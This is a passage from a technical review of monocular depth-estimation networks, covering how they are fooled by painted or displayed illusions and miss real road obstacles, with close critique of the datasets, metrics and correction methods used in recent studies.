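A change from the clean output is also not necessarily an error. A photograph covered with black strokes could show a room behind branches or bars, much like the PDE scenes with a cage in front of the object, so a network could reasonably place the strokes in front of the room. Zhang and colleagues do have some evidence that the depth maps became worse, however. For Depth Anything V2, a score for how well the predicted depth boundaries match the true ones fell from 0.392 to 0.131.

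Their other comparison with true depth is harder to believe. Depth Anything V2's root-mean-square error fell from 4.08 m to 3.51 m when the false edges were present, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to smoother depth maps. An error of 4 m is implausibly large for ordinary rooms. The networks output inverse depth, and Zhang and colleagues describe scaling this output to the true median but don't mention inverting it first. If they didn't invert it, the drop in error doesn't measure a change in accuracy.

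### Street art, whole and cropped

Unlike scrambled edges, the pits, ramps and blocks that street artists paint resemble particular objects, and they look solid from the right position. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of such paintings, including chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements. About 80% were taken outdoors, and about 40% show art on walkways. The researchers outlined every illusion by hand, excluding any real people or objects standing on it. They then cut four random crops from each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop, to make 1,872 pairs of a whole image and a crop.

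In one example, a driving scene includes a road with a deceptive painting on it. Depth Anything V2 predicts a flat road when given the whole scene, but an obstacle when given only the painted part. The paint is the same in both images, so the surroundings must have helped the network predict correctly. This fits the earlier finding by Baradad and colleagues that a suitable background improves the predicted shape of an object.

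The photographs come without measured depth, so Nguyen and colleagues devised two scores that do not need it. Both measure how much the predicted depth bends. For three neighbouring values a, b and c in a depth map, a − 2b + c is zero when the values rise evenly, as in 10, 12, 14, and nonzero when there is a bump, as in 10, 13, 14. The first score adds up the strongest bending inside the outline, for both the whole image and the crop, to measure how much false relief the network predicts. The second is the difference in average bending between the whole image and the crop. Lower is better for both scores.

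Nguyen and colleagues checked the scores on four scenes, using an image editor to replace each illusion with a plausible plain surface. Over 16 crops, the relief score was about 861 for the originals and about 54 for the edited scenes. Mild noise raised the edited scenes' score to 65 at most. The gap is large, but the test covered only four scenes, and removing a painting also removes most of its contrast and detail. A strongly patterned surface that does not suggest depth, such as a tiled floor, would be a better control.

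All the networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested had high scores on the full collection. The large version of Depth Anything scored 495, ZoeDepth 589, Depth Pro 649, the large Depth Anything V2 995, Marigold 1,427 and DepthFM 2,083. Bending was generally stronger in the crops than in the whole images. The researchers attribute Depth Anything V2's higher score than the first version's mainly to its sharper detail, which also sharpens its false shapes.

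However, these scores are a poor basis for ranking networks. On flat ground, disparity changes evenly from row to row, but distance does not. With the KITTI-like values used earlier, the road 40, 60 and 80 pixels below the horizon is 29.7, 19.8 and 14.9 m away, which gives a − 2b + c ≈ 5 instead of zero. The scores would therefore penalize a network that outputs distances even on a flat street, unless its output was first converted to disparity, and the paper mentions no such conversion.

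A network can also get a good relief score despite a serious error, such as predicting a smooth upright panel in the middle of the road, because nothing inside the panel bends. Nguyen and colleagues observed something close to this in the large outdoor version of Depth Anything V2, which sometimes filled the illusion with a smooth patch that followed neither the painting nor the real surface. This is partly why it scored better than the smaller outdoor versions. The second score can also miss errors, because it compares only the amount of bending. It would not change if cropping the image moved a false bump to another part of the painting.

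Neither score measures errors in overall distance, which may also occur with flat patterns. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 metric networks on four recordings of flat surfaces with printed patterns. In 43 of the 44 network-recording pairs, the network consistently placed the scene too near. Because each recording was made separately, this correlation does not show that the patterns caused the error.

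### What a second camera settles

Stereo cameras can detect whether a picture is flat. Suppose a wall 2 m away has a painting on it of a niche that appears 1 m deep. With two cameras 63 mm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, every point of the painting shifts by about 22 pixels between the views. The back of a real niche would shift by about 15.

In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this principle on a larger scale, with a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes containing five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors. Most of the images come from web videos or video generators. For the web videos, they obtained the depth of each illusion by extending the flat surface around it. The real test images, 617 frames from 72 scenes, cover only the first three kinds. A stereo camera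 recorded these images while a laser depth camera measured the true depth. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) includes a similar but smaller set of 26 scenes, in which flat patterns look like holes or transparent surfaces.

The next table compares some of the networks on the real images. DUSt3R and VGGT are general networks that reconstruct a scene from several photographs, and RAFT-Stereo is built to match points between two views.

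| Network | Mean disparity error | Pixels wrong by more than 2 px | Abs Rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 5.81 px | 61.5% | 0.14 |
| Depth Pro, after fitting scale and shift | 4.36 px | 45.0% | 0.09 |
| DUSt3R | 6.74 px | 52.9% | 0.25 |
| VGGT | 6.16 px | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 1.62 px | 24.3% | 0.04 |

RAFT-Stereo had by far the smallest errors. DUSt3R and VGGT did no better than the single-image networks, although they are designed to use more than one view. Yao and colleagues conclude that both still depend strongly on what each picture appears to show. A second view evidently helps only if the network gives enough weight to the match between the views.

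Some of RAFT-Stereo's remaining error may come from a fault in the reference depth. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, found that the released depth places some monitor screens about 2.9 pixels of disparity nearer than the stereo photographs show, so a perfect stereo match would count as wrong by more than 2 pixels. The fault affects 99 of the 455 images they examined, and they rebuilt the depth of those images before testing 12 networks, including Depth Anything 3, MoGe-3 and Depth Pro.

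They counted a network as fooled by an image if its median relative error was larger inside the illusion than outside. This happened in 33.4% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of illusion:

| Illusion | Share of cases counted as fooled |
|---|---|
| Poster beside an object | 59.1% |
| Printed sheet on a table | 47.2% |
| Monitor within a larger scene | 11.7% |
| Monitor filling the frame | 11.5% |

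A network whose errors had nothing to do with the illusions could still have a larger error inside the illusion than outside it about half of the time. The "fooled" label is therefore weak evidence for any single image, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge. Only the posters have a rate above that level. The low rates for monitors suggest that networks often treat a screen as a flat object, perhaps because its frame is visible or because screens are common in training images. Larger networks were not consistently better. The small version of Depth Anything V2 was fooled in 28.2% of cases and the large version in 35.9%. MoGe-3 had the lowest rate, at 21.8%, and the smallest Depth Anything 3 had the highest, at 68.3%.

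Moving one camera can replace the second camera if the scene stays still. Karim and colleagues derive how far it must move sideways to distinguish a flat picture from a real scene with points at depths Z₁ and Z₂:

B > δ / (f · |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|)

Here δ is the smallest reliably detectable difference in image movement. With a focal length of 721 pixels and δ = 1 pixel, a camera must move 8 cm if the picture suggests depths of 10 and 12 m. For 30 and 32 m it must move 67 cm, which is more than the 54 cm between KITTI's stereo cameras. A road painting may therefore be hard to identify at the distance where a fast car would need to react to a real obstacle.

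Their program uses this idea to correct a depth network. It predicts how a second photograph would look if the network's depth map were right and if the region were flat, then chooses the prediction that better matches the actual photograph. After one camera movement, the median error on the illusions fell from 4.35% to 2.98%. With a fixed pair of cameras 63 mm apart, the program could not decide between the two predictions in 69.8% of cases and gave no answer.

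On mirrors and glass, stereo matching measures the distance to the reflected or transmitted scene rather than to the surface itself. On Booster, a dataset of shiny and transparent objects, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than 2 pixels at 67.8% of transparent pixels and 13.1% of the others. Camera movement does not help much either, since the room in a flat mirror shifts exactly like a room behind an opening. The 12 single-image networks also had trouble with mirrors. In 123 photographs with mirrors, they placed the surface behind the glass in 36.9% of cases on average.

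### Training a network to ignore painted shapes

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct Depth Anything V2 itself. They kept its original weights fixed and trained about 4 million additional ones. They used 421 of their scenes for training and kept 47 for testing. Inside each illusion, the training penalises bends in the predicted depth and pulls it towards planes fitted to the surface just outside. Everywhere else, it keeps the output close to that of the original network. The training data also includes ordinary street photographs, to keep the network from learning to flatten everything.

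The relief score fell by 94%, from 995 to 59, and the difference between whole images and crops fell by 87%. The training penalises almost the same bending that the relief score measures, so a large drop is unsurprising. The results on Yao and colleagues' images are more convincing, because those images have measured depth and were not used in training. The table compares the method with simpler ways of training on the same illusions. DA-2K tests whether a network can tell which of two points in a photograph is closer, so guessing would score 50%.

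| Version of Depth Anything V2 | Relief score | Disparity error on Yao and colleagues' images | Correct answers on DA-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 995 | 5.81 px | – |
| Full method | 59 | 1.75 px | 96.1% |
| Fitted plane as the only target | 60 | 2.06 px | 93.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the decoder | 70 | 4.43 px | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder | 28 | 7.63 px | 58.5% |

The full method reduced the disparity error nearly to that of RAFT-Stereo, which uses two images instead of one. The comparison favours the single-image network because its depth maps were first fitted to the true scale. The full method's accuracy on DA-2K stayed high, about one point below the 97.1% scored by a version trained without the penalty on illusions.

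The easiest way for a network to avoid predicting false relief is to predict little relief of any kind, so the relief score needs a second test beside it. In the last row, fine-tuning the encoder gave the lowest score of all, but the network could barely predict which of two points was closer, and its error on the illusions was larger than before training.

The same training helped other networks less, lowering ZoeDepth's relief score from 589 to 335 and Marigold's from 2,009 to 1,127. Even with Depth Anything V2, some illusions remained, including a prominent painted cube and a photorealistic scene at long range.

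Nguyen and colleagues did not test the trained network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. This is the most important gap, because a network that has learned to flatten painted relief could also flatten these slight changes in an otherwise flat surface, which often have markings or a different texture. The dataset of speed bumps and potholes by Elazab and colleagues would suit this test, since it includes measurements of height above the road.

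### The same rule, two kinds of error

A rule based on appearance can miss real objects and detect false ones, as MonoDepth's did with the fridge and the black triangle. Making the rule stricter would produce fewer false objects but more missed ones, and relaxing it would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as a second view or a more reliable feature.

For recent networks, the connection between the two errors is only suggestive. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues tested for false structure but not for missing objects, and neither included MonoDepth. The image features also differ, since MonoDepth responded to a dark region at the base of an object, while a street painting combines shading, perspective and outlines, any of which could produce the false shape.

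DPT's results suggest that a network can be sensitive to false edges without sharing MonoDepth's failure to detect objects that lack shadows. DPT reacted strongly to scrambled edges, with a ratio of 2.34, yet Mortimer and Wünsche found that it detected the fridge without a shadow. The two results come from different networks, however, because they used a smaller version of DPT that had received further training on KITTI.

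The images also differ in how much information they contain about depth. People can see the pasted fridge, so the photograph contains enough information to detect it. A good street painting fools people too, and a tight crop from the artist's chosen viewpoint may look the same as a photograph of a real pit, in which case no network could reliably tell them apart. A photograph of the whole scene usually contains evidence that the surface is flat, so if the network still predicts a pit, the error is more like failing to detect the fridge.

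## Unknown obstacles on real roads

The pasted fridge appeared in MonoDepth's depth map once it had a black shadow, and DPT detected it even without one. A real fridge on the road would have a shadow and natural lighting, so a network might detect it more easily than a pasted one. Several datasets contain photographs of real obstacles that could be used to test this. Newer depth networks seem to detect many such obstacles, but no published study appears to count how many they miss.

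### Datasets of real obstacles

Researchers built these datasets to test segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on objects outside those classes. The labels mark each obstacle's pixels. The best-known dataset is LostAndFound. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), it has 37 types of obstacle, 26 of which appear in both of its subsets. Training a network on one subset would therefore expose it to many of the types of obstacle in the other.

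| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Lost cargo, traffic cones and other small objects on streets and car parks around Stuttgart | 112 stereo videos |
| RoadObstacle | A wider range of objects on German and Swiss roads, in 12 combinations of road, light and weather | 412 test images |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | 13 kinds of object on the road | 20 videos with 1,129 labelled images |
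| Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences | Moving objects such as dogs, rolling balls and skateboards | 44 videos with 938 labelled images |

These obstacles are unknown to a segmentation network trained only on cars, people and other common classes. They may not be unknown to a depth foundation model, which is trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images. The training images for Depth Anything V2 probably include many dogs and cardboard boxes. If the model detects these objects on a road, that doesn't show it would also detect a truly novel one.

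### Comparing a suspicious patch with the road around it

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use a depth network to check whether suspicious parts of the road are solid. Their program needs no training on obstacles and works as follows:

1. SAM 2, a general segmentation model, receives three points on the road ahead, two points higher up that are not road, and a box around the lowest 70% of the image. It outlines the road and gives each pixel a score for how likely it is to be road.
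2. The program marks the pixels that do not look like road and groups neighbouring ones into patches.
3. It discards patches smaller than 200 pixels, which are mostly noise, and large patches at the bottom of the image, which are usually the car's own bonnet.
4. Depth Anything V2 produces a depth map, which the program rescales to run from 0 for the farthest point to 1 for the nearest.
5. The program compares each remaining patch with a ring of road around it, and discards the patch if the two have almost the same depth.

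The last step is meant to remove manhole covers, lane markings and the edges of shadows, which look unlike the rest of the road but lie flat on it. If C is the patch, the ring R consists of the road pixels within r pixels of C, excluding C itself:

R = (dilate(C, r) ∩ road) \ C

The difference in depth is then

Δ = |median of d̂ in C − median of d̂ in R|

where d̂ is the rescaled depth. A patch survives if Δ is at least 0.001. The program uses a ring instead of the whole road because the depth of the road changes from row to row.

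### What a difference of 0.001 means

The standard version of Depth Anything V2 outputs disparity, which increases by an equal amount with each image row down a flat road. In a KITTI-like image, with the horizon about 198 rows above the bottom edge, each row adds roughly 0.005 to the rescaled disparity, so the threshold of 0.001 equals the change over about a fifth of a row. In an image with 1,080 rows and the horizon halfway up, the threshold equals the change over about half a row.

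A box 30 cm high, standing 20 m from the KITTI-like camera, is 11 pixels tall in the image. If the depth map shows the box correctly, its whole front has the disparity of its lowest row. The ring extends above and below the box, so its median disparity is close to that of the road at the box's middle row, more than five rows above the lowest. The two disparities differ by about 0.027, or 27 times the threshold.

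If the network misses the box and predicts flat road there, a symmetrical ring has the same median as the patch, so Δ is zero and the program discards a real obstacle. But the ring is often asymmetrical, because the object has an irregular outline or stands near the edge of the road. If the median row of the ring differs from that of the patch by just one row, Δ is 0.005 and the box passes the check even though the depth map does not show it. An irregular flat marking can pass for the same reason.

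### What the scores show

Varghese and colleagues measured the effect of the depth check with a segment-level F1 score, which compares whole patches with whole obstacles:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of obstacles found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of obstacles missed. The researchers averaged the score over several thresholds for how closely a patch must match an obstacle.

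| Processing | Street Obstacle Sequences | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| After removing the bonnet | 2.91 | 49.14 |
| After also removing small patches | 23.02 | 48.89 |
| After also checking depth | 33.65 | 49.58 |

The depth check can only discard patches, so the gain on Street Obstacle Sequences must come from removing false detections without losing too many real obstacles. Depth Anything V2 evidently gave many false patches the same depth as the road, and did this less often for real obstacles. On LostAndFound, the check made little difference.

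The scores do not show how many real obstacles the check discarded. Suppose there are 100 obstacles and the program finds 50 of them before the check. An F1 of 23.02 then implies about 284 false detections. The score would rise to 33.65 if the check removed 137 false detections and no real obstacles, or if it removed 186 false detections and 10 of the 50 detected obstacles.

Varghese and colleagues write that their method preserves recall, the share of obstacles found, "by construction". This claim is too strong, because any step that discards patches can discard a real obstacle. The tiny threshold makes such losses less likely, but it also makes passing the check weak evidence that an obstacle appears in the depth map. The paper gives no count of obstacles missing from the depth maps. It also can't provide evidence about obstacles that SAM 2 mistakes for road, because the depth check never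 examines them.

The program's good results elsewhere are even weaker evidence about depth. On RoadObstacle it reached an F1 of 43.2, compared with 9.4 for the best of the simpler methods tested, but there is no score for the program without the depth check. Much of its success depends on how it uses SAM 2. On Street Obstacle Sequences, its pixel-level score was 93.34 out of 100 with all the points and the box, but only 7.05 with a single point to indicate the road.

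A painted illusion could pass both stages. SAM 2 might flag it because it looks unlike ordinary road, and depth networks sometimes mistake such paintings for solid shapes.

The existing labels would allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare the predicted depth inside each labelled obstacle's outline with the obstacle's true depth and with the depth of the road that would be visible if the obstacle were absent. LostAndFound's stereo images could supply the true depth. The share of obstacles whose predicted depth is closer to that of the road would show how often the network misses an obstacle.

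### Missing steps in depth

The closest measurement of this kind comes mostly from indoor scenes. *RealOOB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the boundaries where one surface hides another in 520 images. Depth should change abruptly at these boundaries, as it should along the sides and top of a fridge. For the 209 images with measured depth, *RealOOB* tests whether six depth networks predict a change at the boundary pixels where the true change is large enough to measure reliably. The table shows four of the networks.

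| Network | No measurable step | Correct side predicted to be closer |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything | 25.6% | 66.6% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 19.8% | 72.2% |
| MoGe-2 | 18.7% | 73.2% |
| Depth Pro | 17.2% | 74.4% |

At the remaining pixels, the networks predicted a step but put the wrong side in front. For Depth Pro, the best of the six, two-thirds of the errors were steps it failed to predict. When it did predict a step, it put the correct side in front 89% of the time.

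Even recent networks therefore often miss depth steps, but these figures do not measure the share of objects missed. A network could lose a fifth of the boundary pixels around every chair and still show all the chairs, or it could lose the whole outline of a few small objects and get the others right. The figures also include boundaries within a single object, such as a fold in a curtain, which matter less for avoiding collisions.

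The nearest equivalent on roads is the test on speed bumps and potholes by Elazab and colleagues, in which the average height error was 10.6 cm for Depth Anything V2 and 5.1 cm for MoGe-2. These results do not give a detection rate either, because a network that replaced an 8 cm speed bump with flat road would be wrong by at most 8 cm. Speed bumps are also a familiar part of the road, although networks may treat them as flat.

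Elazab, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-from-Mono*, propose measuring height relative to distance. Their network predicts γ = h/Z, where h is a point's height above the road and Z its distance, along with the slope of the road. With a level camera at height Y above a flat road, distance then follows from

Z = fY/(y − y_h + fγ)

For a point on the road, γ is zero and this becomes the ordinary position formula. When the network misses an obstacle, it predicts zero in a region where γ should be positive. Smoothing away a small bump produces about as large an error in γ as misjudging a tree.

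The two measures can rank networks differently. On a dataset of road surfaces, after correction for overall scale, MoGe-2 had a lower depth error than Depth Pro (an Abs Rel of 0.037 against 0.065) but a higher average error in γ (0.027 against 0.016). Calculating γ requires fitting a plane to each depth map, which could explain part of the difference. One of the γ scores in *Gamma-from-Mono* can still hide a missed obstacle because it counts any error below 0.01 as correct. For a box 15 cm high and 20 m away, γ is at most 0.0075, so a network could miss the box completely and still be scored as correct.

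### Blurred edges, phantom obstacles and thin branches

A network can also detect an object but blur its outline. The benchmark *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) counted predicted points that float in empty space between an object and its background. These floating points made up 20% to 26% of the points near depth edges for Depth Anything V2, depending on the version, and 46% for MoGe-2. MoGe-2 still had the best overall shape accuracy of the single-image networks.

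*An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) describes how such points formed large phantom obstacles that could block a robot's path. The stack finds sharp changes in the disparity map and ignores all pixels within five pixels of them. This let the robot pass behind obstacles, but it could also delete real ones, because every part of an object less than ten pixels wide lies within five pixels of its edge. With KITTI's focal length, ten pixels correspond to 28 cm at a distance of 20 m.

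Thin objects such as wires and branches are a particular problem for drones, which have to avoid them. *UCorr* (2025) presents a network that detects wires and estimates their depth. It also introduces its own measure of wire depth, because a wire may be only one pixel wide or less. In *Low-Cost Stereo Vision for Robust 3D Positioning of Thin Radiata Pine Branches* (2026), MiDaS and Depth Anything both recovered the shape of a branch in front of a drone's camera, but the predicted depth changed only slightly when the branch was 2 m away instead of 1 m. Unlike MonoDepth with the fridge, the networks had detected the obstacle, but their output was no use for deciding how far the drone could fly.

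The danger of a missed obstacle depends on how the robot uses the depth map. Many mapping programs mark a direction as free if the sensor detects nothing there, on the assumption that it detects every obstacle within range. *MonoSpheres* (2025) rejects this assumption for single cameras and says depth networks are not yet reliable enough for safe navigation in unknown environments. Its drones instead estimate depth from their own movement, and its mapping and planning allow for gaps in those estimates.

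### Finding obstacles by erasing them

An obstacle detector can work without depth. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that relies on most obstacles looking different from the road around them. A program erases a 200-pixel-wide square of road, and a network repaints it to match the surroundings. If the square contained a box, the repainted version usually shows plain road. The program repeats this with overlapping squares, repainting most of the road about 11 times, and then blends the results.

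Repainting also changes cracks, markings and other harmless details, so a second network compares the original with the repainted image to identify which differences indicate an obstacle. Lis and colleagues trained this network on synthetic examples, made by cutting people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes images and pasting them onto the road at small sizes. The pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, which made the network too sensitive to fine detail. The researchers therefore blurred the images and added noise that resembled rough asphalt.

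The program was tested on images from LostAndFound and on 160 new images of unusual objects in seven scenes. The scores below are average precision, measured here over pixels instead of boxes.

| Version | New images, daylight | LostAndFound test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Without repainting | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Without added noise | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Repainting with a simple colour comparison | 15.3 | 23.1 |

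The best competing method scored 70.8 on the new daylight images. Erasing contributes little to the program's success. The score fell by only 2 to 3 points when the second network received two copies of the original image, with no repainting. Most of the performance evidently comes from training on pasted objects, which taught the network to recognise real obstacles of other kinds.

The cars in MonoDepth's KITTI training images had shadows, but the objects pasted into this network's training images were cut out along their outlines, without their shadows. This difference matters for the fridge because training on the pasted objects would have done little to teach the network to treat a shadow as the sign of an obstacle. Lis and colleagues did not test this directly, for instance by comparing obstacles with and without shadows.

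In snow, their method's score on the new images fell to 55.3, although most competing methods scored below 3. The method also searches only the area that a separate segmentation network identifies as drivable, and on the LostAndFound test images that network left some obstacles outside this area. To find 95% of all obstacle pixels in those images, the method would have had to mark 99.1% of the clear road as obstacles too, compared with only 1.0% if it had used the true road area. Lis and colleagues argue that the missed obstacles pose no danger because the car would not drive outside the area it considers drivable.

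The program does not estimate distance, but it could supply the obstacle outline that MonoDepth lacked. The outline usually includes the point where the obstacle touches the ground. The position formula would then give the distance from that point, whether the obstacle was a car or a fridge.
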